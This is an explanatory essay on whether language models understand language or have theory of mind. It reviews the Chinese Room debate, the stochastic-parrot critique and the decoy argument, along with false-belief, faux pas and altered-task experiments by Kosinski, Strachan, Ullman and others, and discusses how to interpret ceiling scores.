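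Kosinski accepts that there is no understanding in the room, but thinks it a misleading picture of a neural network. The man follows explicit if-then instructions, as older AI programs did. In a neural network, only a single unit resembles the man, because it processes its input by a rule and passes on the result. A network can have properties that none of its units has, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although none of her neurons does. Kosinski develops this into an argument by small steps:

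1. Start with one neuron-sized Chinese Room, whose operator follows instructions for imitating a neuron. It understands nothing.
2. Add more rooms and connect them in layers, as in a language model. Once there are a few million, train the network to predict the next word in Chinese texts. With enough training, it will write fluent Chinese and solve false-belief tasks.
3. Keep adding and rearranging rooms, and equip them to imitate everything a neuron does, until the network is a perfect working replica of a Chinese speaker's brain.

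Kosinski thinks the replica deserves credit for understanding and theory of mind, because the original brain does. If so, theory of mind must appear somewhere between the single room and the replica. He leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

The argument works against anyone who thinks a system made of rule-following parts can't understand anything, but only if they agree about the replica, and Searle does not. In 1980 he imagined a man working the valves on a network of water pipes that copied the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and he denied that either the man or the pipes understood Chinese. Kosinski cites other writers who agree with him about the replica but offers no argument that would persuade Searle. The contrast between neural networks and if-then instructions doesn't help much either. A very patient person with a list of a model's weights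 could do all its arithmetic by hand, so the book in the Chinese Room could contain a neural network.

The argument also does not settle where language models stand, because its third step reorganises the network as well as enlarging it. An engineer could turn a pocket calculator into a brain replica by adding and rearranging enough parts, but this would not show whether the calculator understands arithmetic.

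### What human words lead people to expect

People attribute minds to things on slight evidence. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict and fear. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, credited it with empathy. The impression that a mind is behind some text is therefore weak evidence of one, even when the impression is strong.

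*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) is mainly about what people infer when words normally used for humans are applied to models. Suppose Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for years, which country is south of Rwanda. He says Burundi, and so does BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. It is natural to say that both knew the answer. Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea why she wants to know, and can look at a map if she doubts him, so someone who hears that he "knows" the answer can reasonably expect all this of him. It would be a mistake to expect it of BOT.

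Shanahan also distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. He argues that the bare model predicts the next word, which is different from knowing a fact. Most people know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact. He thinks it makes more sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, which would require it to be able to check its statements against the world and revise them.

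Shanahan's argument does not rule out machines having beliefs. He was writing about systems of 2022 and early 2023, and many current systems search the web, run code and correct their answers when they see the results. By his standard, talk of belief is less misleading for these systems than for BOT. He would still urge caution, because people's expectations of one another depend on having grown up in a shared world, and a system that consults a website has not grown up in that world.

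### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot". They meant that it stitches together word sequences from its training data according to how likely words are to combine, without any reference to meaning. People use words to convey something to someone, but a model trained on text has only the words. They warned that readers would see intentions behind fluent text where there were none. Much of their paper was about other risks of very large models, including energy use and prejudices in the training data.

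Original output doesn't refute the phrase, because a system can stitch words together in new ways. Many people think it does because they take the phrase to mean that models repeat stored sentences. Shanahan, who shares some of the same worries, says that a model could not solve unfamiliar problems by cutting and pasting fragments of text. In his example, a prompt contains "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", followed by "crick, crack ->", and the likely continuation is "cruck", which completes the pattern without copying it. Original work, such as the geometry proof of May 2026, refutes the claim that models only copy, but it doesn't settle whether they attach meaning to their words. For the same reason, the phrase is not a prediction that models will be useless.

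Another misreading extends the claim from meaning to reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, take the phrase to mean mimicry "without any understanding or reasoning". But formal reasoning doesn't depend on what the words mean. As Shanahan points out, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A theorem prover can reach this conclusion without understanding anything. Shanahan would trust a prover because its computation follows the structure of the logic, and would fully trust a bare language model only if researchers found a similar mechanism inside it.

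Floridi and colleagues argue that models don't reason, at least not in the way they seem to. Their argument concerns abduction, the inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They argue that models produce plausible explanations of this kind because the training data is full of people's explanations. The models don't check whether the explanations are true. This is a fair criticism of a model on its own, but a system that runs tests and revises its answer does some of this checking.

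Their other reason is that the underlying process is stochastic, or governed by probabilities. A stochastic process can still involve reasoning, as one of their own examples helps to show. Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to other people, but anyone who sees the coin can predict them. Whether a process counts as stochastic depends on the level of description. Similarly, saying that a model picks a token from a probability distribution describes only the last step, not how the network computed the probabilities.

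### Models as decoys

Scientists who use language models to study people face a different risk. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) call today's AI systems "decoys" that look enough like human minds to distort researchers' picture of human thought. They blame this partly on what they call makeism, the assumption that building something that thinks would be enough to explain thinking. Van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) again warns against mistaking artefacts for theories of cognition.

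They are right that predicting something does not explain it. Sailors could predict the tides from tables long before anyone explained them by the moon's gravity, and a model that predicts people's answers may explain them no better than the tables explained the tides. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) distinguishes functional systems, which match only people's outputs, from structural models, which also copy features of the natural mechanism and so can help test theories about it. This distinction is much like the one between weak and strong equivalence. The paper classes IBM's Watson and all the main current AI systems as functional.

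van Rooij and colleagues also make a much stronger claim. They argue that nobody can build a system with human-like thought by machine learning in any realistic amount of time, so any system built soon can only be a decoy. To prove this, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method. She needs only a program, below a certain size, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

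Their proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives sample inputs, each with a correct answer of 0 or 1, and must determine whether some small, fast program gets every answer right or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. This problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows impossibly fast as the inputs get longer. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could apply it to the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts failed, there was probably none. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it cannot exist.

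Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof requires too much of the learning method. It requires a method that can learn from any data a computer can generate efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia needs only one that can learn from human behaviour. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; for instance, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules. A method that exploits this structure may work on human data and fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The same proof would also show that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, though that task is easy.

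The objection succeeds, so researchers can't rely on the theorem to assume that every human-like model is a decoy. They have to test whether a particular model is a misleading guide to a particular ability. The objection doesn't show that machine learning can produce human-like thought, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

### The opposite bias

Researchers can also be too reluctant to credit machines with abilities. Turing noted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of this bias. One is to treat every failure on a test as a lack of ability, which ignores the difference between competence and performance. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful strategy just because people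 don't use it.

Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that learns a general method for adding numbers, different from the one people use. The model can add, and may do it better than people. Their criterion is whether the method is general and flexible, which rules out a lookup table.

Human abilities are a reasonable starting point for studying language models, since people provide both the only undisputed examples of thinking in language and the training data. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start there, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability included facts about neurons, no silicon system could have it, and testing for it would be pointless. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) similarly recommends borrowing methods from research on animals to avoid overstating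 or understating what AI systems can do.

This is compatible with the more modest part of the decoy argument. A model with its own general method for addition would be good at adding but a poor guide to how people add, because it would match their behaviour without matching their process. There would still be no reason to say that the model only pretends to add.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a very different process could count as thinking. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models don't think. On their view, if the models did think, they would have to be rational, but their inferences would be bad, so they would not be rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that bad inferences are still inferences, so a model that reasoned badly would be thinking. A teacher who finds a faulty inference in a pupil's homework,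 for example, doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest instead that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that the fish had been poisoned. Reasons don't break the association, but it can weaken through extinction (meeting the smell repeatedly without being sick) or counterconditioning (linking the smell to something pleasant). Gottlieb and colleagues therefore propose that a step from one mental state to another is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it.

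They apply the test to the ways people change language models. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after further training on Wikipedia, where that sequence is rare. They count this as extinction. Training on raters' scores is more like counterconditioning, because a low score discourages an output.

Conversation is the hardest case for this view. If a user points out a false premise and the model withdraws its conclusion, the model seems to be responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversation is tricky to classify but deny that it changes models by rational means. The test also has a more general weakness, because how a step can be changed is only indirect evidence of how it works. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that learned a general algorithm for a kind of addition through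 training alone. Nobody can reason with such a network, so if its steps were mental, the test would class them as associative even though they carry out an algorithm. Gottlieb and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Cameron Buckner's theory that inference is itself a refined form of association, which would mean that an associative thinker could still reason.

### Choosing words

Suppose a model completes the Sally-Anne story by writing that Sally will look in the basket. A researcher can report this in functional terms by saying that the model gave "basket" a higher probability than "box", which is a claim only about output. Shanahan also accepts saying that a model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, since people say the same of an encyclopedia. But "the model encodes Sally's belief separately from the ball's location" is a claim about the network's internal activity, and measurements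 could refute it. Functional terms can also hide a pattern. Saying that the model's answers depend on what each character has seen is more informative than listing probabilities for a hundred stories.

Others keep the mental terms but qualify them. Kosinski writes of a "ToM-like ability", and Freire and colleagues allow "as-if" descriptions of goals, memory and inference. Someone who says that a model acts as if it tracks Sally's beliefs should expect it to give sensible answers to new stories too, but need not hold any view about how it produces them. James Strachan and colleagues likewise caution that human-like answers need not come from human-like cognition. People who repeat the claim can easily drop the qualification. It also helps to spell out what the qualification excludes, as in "the model predicts where Sally will look, but may not do so by considering what she believes". If readers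 are told only that "the model understands that Sally is mistaken", they may expect everything that they would expect of a person who understood it.

A third option is to introduce new terms. Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy but has no human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Gottlieb and colleagues use "a-thinking" for associative thinking and "i-thinking" for inference. Millière and Rathkopf expect that research on models may eventually produce new categories for explaining what machines do well and badly. Anyone who introduces such a term claims that it names a distinct kind of thing, and needs to explain how to recognise one. "A-thinking" comes with a test, which critics can dispute. "Agentic tool" is easier to understand, but "agentic" may still suggest to many readers the human-like intentions that the definition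 excludes.

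## Standard psychological tests given to models and people

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a paper suggesting that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training. The paper set off a lively debate, and he revised his tests twice before it appeared in a journal in 2024. Developers have since replaced the models he tested, so his scores don't describe current ones.

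### Forty tasks and a bag of popcorn

Kosinski used 40 false-belief tasks. Twenty followed the pattern of the Sally-Anne story, and the other twenty were unexpected contents tasks, in which a container holds something different from what its label suggests. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so he needed new ones. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the training data came from before September 2021.

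In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so the model can't succeed by picking the more frequent word. The model completes two sentences in separate runs. The first, about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, checks whether the model has followed the story. The second, about what she tells a friend she has found, tests whether it can predict her belief. In 1,000 runs of each, GPT-4 always completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate".

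A model could get this right by assuming that characters are always mistaken, or by repeating whatever is on the label. Kosinski therefore added three controls in which Sam's belief is true.

| Version | What changes | What Sam should tell her friend | How often GPT-4 gave that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Nothing | Chocolate | 100% |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | 88.5% |
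| Correct label | The label reads "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed protagonist | A cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | Popcorn | 99.6% |

He also wrote a reversed version of each story, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. That made eight scenarios with two prompts each, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 prompts right. Someone choosing at random between the two snacks would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

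Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the original story one sentence at a time and asked for both completions after each sentence. Once the story mentioned that the bag held popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. The prediction began to shift when the story mentioned the label, and settled on chocolate when the story made clear that Sam didn't look inside. The prediction therefore changed at the points where Sam's belief should change.

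The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the forty tasks. Two earlier models, GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, solved 20%, and smaller and older models solved none. GPT-4 did better on the contents tasks (90%) than on the Sally-Anne tasks (60%). Kosinski compares its overall score to that of six-year-olds, using a review of 178 studies of children. The comparison is rough, because psychologists don't usually require a child to answer 16 questions correctly to pass one task.

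### From 90% to 20%

The models' scores fell as Kosinski improved the tests. In the first version of the study, davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. It solved 60% after Kosinski corrected flaws that reviewers had found in the stories, and 20% after he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell much less with the same changes, from 95% to 75%. Other papers quote different figures. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, for example, gives 90% for GPT-4 and 35% for davinci-003, probably from an intermediate version of the study.

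A longer test with all-or-nothing scoring lowers the score of any model that makes mistakes, so the last drop in davinci-003's score is not enough to show that it had been assuming that characters are always wrong. Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly with probability p, whatever the story. A task has four prompts without the controls and 16 with them, so the model's chance of solving it falls from p⁴ to p¹⁶. If p⁴ is 0.6, then p¹⁶ is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Davinci-003's actual score with the controls was 20%, slightly better than that.

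The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which they probably are not, since a model that misreads one story may get several prompts wrong. Still, it shows that the fall from 60% to 20% is weak evidence of a shortcut. Separate scores for each control would be better evidence. By the same calculation, a model that got 98% of individual prompts right would solve only about 72% of the tasks, so GPT-4 could have scored 75% while making very few mistakes.

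### Three explanations and a reply

Kosinski considers three explanations for the correct answers, one of which is that the models remembered the endings of similar stories. He thinks using new stories makes this less likely, and argues that a model would need an ability like theory of mind to adapt a remembered ending to the controls and reversed versions. The model would certainly need to be sensitive to what Sam has seen and heard, but whether that amounts to theory of mind depends on what else the term covers.

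The models may also have got the answers by luck or from some pattern in the wording. Luck is very unlikely to produce the right answers to 16 prompts, and a pattern would have to give the right answer to each of eight nearly identical stories. Kosinski accepts that memory and patterns probably explain some of the answers. The remaining possibility is that the models solved some tasks by tracking what the characters believed.

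He also reports a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two types of task, and suggests that both depend on a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs. The correlation is weak evidence for this. Most of the 11 models scored at or near zero on both types, and the larger, newer ones were better at almost everything, so a general improvement in following stories would produce the same correlation.

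Kosinski asks critics to interpret models' failures as carefully as their successes. He gives the example of disadvantaged children who failed an intelligence-test question because they had never heard of a regatta. Likewise, a model that fails a test involving a transparent container may have trouble with transparency rather than with beliefs.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that published his study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply that simpler explanations remain. They start from Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal research against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. They admit that the rule may lack justification, but think that ignoring simple associative explanations is also a mistake. In their view, developers probably trained newer models specifically on theory-of-mind tasks,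 because those models improved so suddenly. A model trained this way should attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles the familiar pattern, even if the container is transparent. They also point out that people with theory of mind wrote the training texts and rated the outputs, so a model might pass by recognising patterns in those texts and ratings. To test this, they propose tasks with a radically different structure, since changing only the names and objects isn't enough.

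Their call for several converging kinds of evidence is reasonable, and they don't claim that models can't have theory of mind. Their suspicion about special training is weaker. Their only evidence for it is the jump in scores, and GPT-4 also improved on many tests unrelated to false beliefs. Special training wouldn't settle the question anyway, because some studies find that training improves children's theory of mind too. Kosinski's point about regattas also counts against the test with the transparent container.

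"Pattern recognition" must be made more specific before it can compete with Kosinski's explanation. Kosinski thinks that models learned whatever ability they have from text full of characters with differing beliefs, so both sides trace the ability to human writing. They disagree about whether the models learned a general way of working out beliefs or something tied to a familiar type of story.

### Five tests instead of one

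Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used five kinds of test in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, because someone could pass false-belief tasks with a trick that fails on other tests of social understanding. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, and each model took each test in 15 separate chats. All the data come from 2023. Of the 1,907 human participants, only 250 took the main tests, about 50 per test, and the rest took part in follow-up experiments.

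| Test | What it requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Say where someone will look for an object moved in their absence | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Tell whether a speaker means what they say | Better than people | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Work out what an indirect remark is asking for | Better than people | No clear difference | Worse |
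| Strange stories | Explain why someone says something that isn't literally true, such as a lie or a bluff | Better than people | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Say whether someone who made a hurtful remark knew the fact that made it hurtful | Worse than people | Much worse | Better |

Four of the tests were already public, so Strachan and colleagues wrote additional stories with the same logic but different details. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the old ones, so it was probably not repeating answers from its training data. They acknowledge that this check works less well for the false-belief and faux pas tests. The stories within each test all have the same structure, so a trick that works on an old story will probably work on a new one.

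The 15 chats are repeated runs of one model, so the spread between them measures how much its answers vary by chance. The spread between people also includes real differences in ability. "Better than people" means that the model's typical score was higher than that of a sample of adults recruited online.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The last question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, as it is for every story in the test. Strachan and colleagues based their main score on this question alone because some people had answered "no" to an earlier question, about whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, to avoid blaming a speaker who had merely forgotten.

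GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but it often answered the last question by saying that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. This is strictly true, though people answer "no" because they assume that a friend who knew wouldn't say such a thing. Among 349 responses from the two GPT models, only two said that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three hypotheses:

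- **Failure of inference.** GPT-4 can't work out what the speaker knew, because this depends on social norms that the story doesn't mention.
- **Buridan's ass.** GPT-4 can produce the right explanation but doesn't rank it above the alternatives. The name comes from the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally attractive bales of hay.
- **Hyperconservatism.** GPT-4 ranks the right explanation first but doesn't commit to it without firmer evidence.

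All three hypotheses fit the original answers. To separate them, Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. If GPT-4 couldn't make the inference, it should still fail to produce the right explanation. If it couldn't rank the explanations, it should call them equally likely. If it was only being cautious, it should now say that Lisa probably didn't know. GPT-4 gave this last answer for every story. GPT-3.5 also improved a lot, though it missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

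This result favoured hyperconservatism, but the right answer to the new question was always "didn't know", so a model that gave that answer regardless of the story would also get a perfect score. This was a serious possibility because LLaMA2-70B, which had done worst overall, scored 100% on the original faux pas test in all but one of its chats.

### A control for lucky bias

Strachan and colleagues then wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion ten years later, he meets Amanda from his English class. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes the boy hasn't come. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third version, she asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which implies that she recognises him. A model's answers should change across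 the three versions if it uses Amanda's remark to work out what she knows, and stay the same if it has a fixed bias.

As expected, a new sample of 900 people answered "didn't know" more often after the faux pas, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge, than they did for the neutral version. Both GPT models showed the same pattern. LLaMA2-70B also gave more "didn't know" answers to the faux pas version than to the neutral one, so its answers depended somewhat on the story. But its answers did not clearly differ between the neutral version and the one where Amanda evidently recognised Michael. For every version, including the one where Amanda only asks for the bar, its answers also indicated that somebody had said something they shouldn't have.

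LLaMA2's earlier success was therefore probably due to a bias towards attributing ignorance, which happened to match the answer key. On the original scores alone, it would have ranked above both GPT-4 and people.

The same control supports the explanation of GPT-4's failure. GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers (47%) to the neutral version, compared with 9% for people. When the remark implied knowledge, GPT-4 was still unsure in 17 of 90 answers, while no person was. It was less willing than people to commit even when asked only what was more likely. The reason for this caution is less certain. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop the model making things up may have caused it. Comparing the model before and after that training would test this, but outsiders couldn't do so with GPT-4.

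The analysis is persuasive because each hypothesis predicted a different result and the researchers then tested their preferred explanation against a new alternative. They learned more from the one test GPT-4 failed than from the four it passed.

### When the same test is not equally hard

Strachan and colleagues distinguish competence from performance here. GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably knew, but it didn't answer the original question as people do.

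The false-belief task illustrates why Strachan and colleagues are cautious about inferring human-like cognition from human-like answers. People have to set aside their own knowledge of where the ball is, but the researchers suggest that a model with no body and no point of view may have nothing to set aside. If so, a perfect score would require less of the model than of a child, and the two would be solving different problems even though they gave the same answers. This suggestion is speculative, because a model also has to keep the ball's real location from determining its answer about Sally.

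They make a similar argument about faux pas. People have to act on their guesses about others and dislike social uncertainty, so they settle on the most likely explanation. A model in a chat window doesn't need to settle on one. This is plausible, but training against unsupported statements could explain just as well why GPT-4 avoids doing so.

### Longer chains of belief

Adults often keep track of several mental states at once. "Anna hopes that Ben knows that Carla wants Dev to believe her" contains four. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested statements with two to six. They wrote seven short stories about everyday situations such as competition at work, infidelity and a death. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states and ten of similar length about facts, which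 checked whether readers had followed the story. For each statement, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to "true" and "false".

The paper appeared in January 2026, but its models are from the same period as the earlier studies. GPT-4 got 89% of the mental-state statements right and people got 90%. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, got 84%. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and Google's LaMDA answered "true" to everything, which gave it 50%. Both people and GPT-4 did better on statements about facts than on those about mental states.

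According to the paper's summary, GPT-4 did better than adults on statements with six mental states, by 93% to 82%, but the paper's own test found no significant difference. There were only 14 such statements, each tested under four conditions, so the gap is about six answers out of 56. The significant difference was on statements with five mental states, where people got 98% and GPT-4 got 82%.

To get the human score, Street and colleagues collected more than 29,000 responses, with each person judging one statement, and used the majority's answer to each statement as the human answer. If 70% of people judged each statement correctly, the average person would score 70%, but the majority would score 100%. GPT-4 was therefore compared with a group's majority answers, which are usually more accurate than one typical adult's.

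Human scores also differ between versions of the same basic task. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 false-belief scenarios by Sean Trott and colleagues, which later became part of a larger set of tests called EPITOME. People answered the false-belief questions correctly 83% of the time. In Strachan and colleagues' study, five of 51 people made a mistake on the new false-belief stories. A model that scored 90% would do better than people on the first set and worse than people on the second.

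The EPITOME scenarios include matching versions in which the character sees the object move. Some versions describe where the character goes to get the object, without using words like "thinks". The researchers tested OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data, and searched that data for the stories without finding them. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same search for GPT-4.

### Newer models and harder batteries

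*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,500 multiple-choice items covering 46 kinds of task. The newest models, such as GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from late 2025, got more than 80% right overall, compared with 45% to 55% for Llama 2 models from 2023. On most items taken from earlier test batteries, the models' average scores were 90% to 100%.

The tasks that Tong and colleagues added were harder. Models did worst at working out what someone else can see, with a median score of about 20%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so they favoured wrong answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a test about hidden emotions, which children pass relatively late. It scored only 62% on the see-know task, which tests the link between what people perceive and what they know, and which children usually master early. Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably simulate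 theory of mind by matching patterns in language.

If the tests are fair, a different order of difficulty suggests a different process, but some of the tests may not be fair. They describe scenes in words, while children learn about seeing by looking at things. The prompt asked models to give only the letter of their answer, so they couldn't write out a spatial layout first. The spatial construction task, which asks what someone would see from another position, repeats five puzzles with different nouns, so missing a few of those puzzles could produce a very low score.

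The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to help write items for 44 of the 46 tasks. When its answer differed from a human annotator's, the researchers reviewed the item and revised or discarded it. This would tend to raise GPT-5.1's score, so its 62% is harder to dismiss as unfairly low. The human comparison figure measures how often trained annotators agreed with each other, and no children took this version of the tests.

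Models now score well above people on some tests. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a study in which six models each took five tests of emotional intelligence ten times. They averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human figure came from psychologists' original validation studies, so the people and the models didn't take the tests under the same conditions.

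*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories to test mentalization, or inferring what others believe and intend. In the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose to work or shirk, while a computer program played an employer who chose whether to inspect and adapted to the player's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game and more than people did at rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better against opponents that reasoned further ahead, while people did slightly worse against them. The researchers collected the models' data between August and October 2025.

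The models had at least one advantage. Each prompt listed the last ten rounds, but people had to remember them and choose within three or four seconds.

Results from the other models show that a model can earn more without understanding its opponent better. When Sohail and colleagues asked three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, all three earned more, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's predictions were less accurate than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so predicting first may have helped Gemini by making its choices less repetitive.

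Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices. In the inspection game, the decision model that best fitted both people and GPT-5 was one in which players consider how their own choices will influence the opponent. Simulations based on it reproduced how often people switched but underestimated how often GPT-5 did. In rock-paper-scissors, different decision models fitted people and GPT-5 best. GPT-5 did at least as well as people in both games, but the evidence that it made its choices in the same way is much weaker.

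### What a ceiling score is worth

When everyone does well on a test, it can't show which model is better or which stories are harder, and it leaves few model mistakes to compare with people's.

What else a high score is worth depends on the rival explanations, as LLaMA2's faux pas result shows. Let T be the hypothesis that the model works out what the speaker knew, B the hypothesis that it always answers "didn't know", and S a perfect score. The score changes the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of

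P(S | T) / P(S | B)

On the original test, both probabilities are close to 1, so a perfect score hardly changes the odds. On the version with three endings, B predicts identical answers and T predicts different ones, so the results can change the odds a lot. Results on Kosinski's controls can likewise change the odds of the hypothesis that a model treats every character as mistaken.

These designs don't exclude every simple procedure. A model might solve the popcorn tasks without any wider understanding of minds, by following the rule that characters believe whatever they last saw or heard from someone they trust. But people may also use such a rule for easy stories, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the false-belief task as a measure of human mental-state reasoning too. A perfect score may therefore be weaker evidence of reasoning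 about beliefs, in both people and models, than the name of the test suggests.

High scores on the old test batteries also become weaker evidence of a general method over time. Both Kosinski and Strachan et al. put their stories online, where developers of later models could have collected them as training data. GPT-4 had almost certainly never seen the stories, so its success on them was better evidence than a newer model's success would be.

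Even so, ceiling scores have refuted some confident expectations about the limits of systems trained on text. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* recounts an earlier study in which GPT-3 models scored at most 60% on a false-belief test, while people scored 90% to 100%. Language models exceeded that 60% within a year or so.

A high score on the ordinary version of a test also makes a failure on a changed version easier to interpret. If a model gets the ordinary Sally-Anne story right almost every time but makes a mistake when the box is transparent, the change is the most likely cause. If it can't follow the ordinary story at all, the same mistake reveals little about whether it understands transparency.

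## Altered tests and the problem of fair comparison

An altered test is a standard test with a small change that makes the familiar answer wrong. If a change to the Sally-Anne story gives Sally a different belief, a model that works out what she believes should change its answer. If the model repeats the old answer, its success on the standard test may have come from a shortcut, such as naming the first hiding place in any similar story.

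In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) explains the logic with multiplication. Suppose a machine gets a hundred easy products right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%. But a general multiplication method would also work on larger numbers, so the one failure is better evidence about the machine's method than the hundred successes.

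This reasoning assumes that anyone with the ability will find the altered version easy, and that the change adds no unrelated difficulty. But many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong without a pencil. Most of the dispute over altered tests is about whether these assumptions hold.

### The transparent bag

Tomer Ullman altered the popcorn story from the first version of Kosinski's study. In the original, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes it is full of chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam should believe that it holds popcorn, whatever the label says. The model still gave 95% to chocolate and 0% to popcorn.

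He made seven other changes, some to this story and some to another in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Story | Change | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
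| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

All four cat stories keep a sentence from the original saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away (in the last story, it says neither man knows). John does know after the phone call, so a reader might take the sentence as a hint that he is still mistaken. The popcorn stories don't have this problem.

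The model did not fail every question. When it had to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted to have found the transparent bag, loves eating, it preferred popcorn to chocolate by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported a failure here too, but Ullman later traced it to an extra space before one sentence, which had led the model to prefer chocolate by 53% to 39%. Because such a small change can reverse an answer, a single failure can be as accidental as a single success. This kind of accident is less likely to explain eight wrong answers with probabilities of 87% or more.

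Kosinski argued that if models pass theory-of-mind tests, either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects this choice, and would do so even if a future model passed every altered version. As with the mirror test, a score that is good evidence of an ability in a child can be poor evidence of it in a machine. He also recommends starting from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people see minds too readily. That is a reasonable starting point, but he does not say what evidence would overturn it.

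### More stories and newer models

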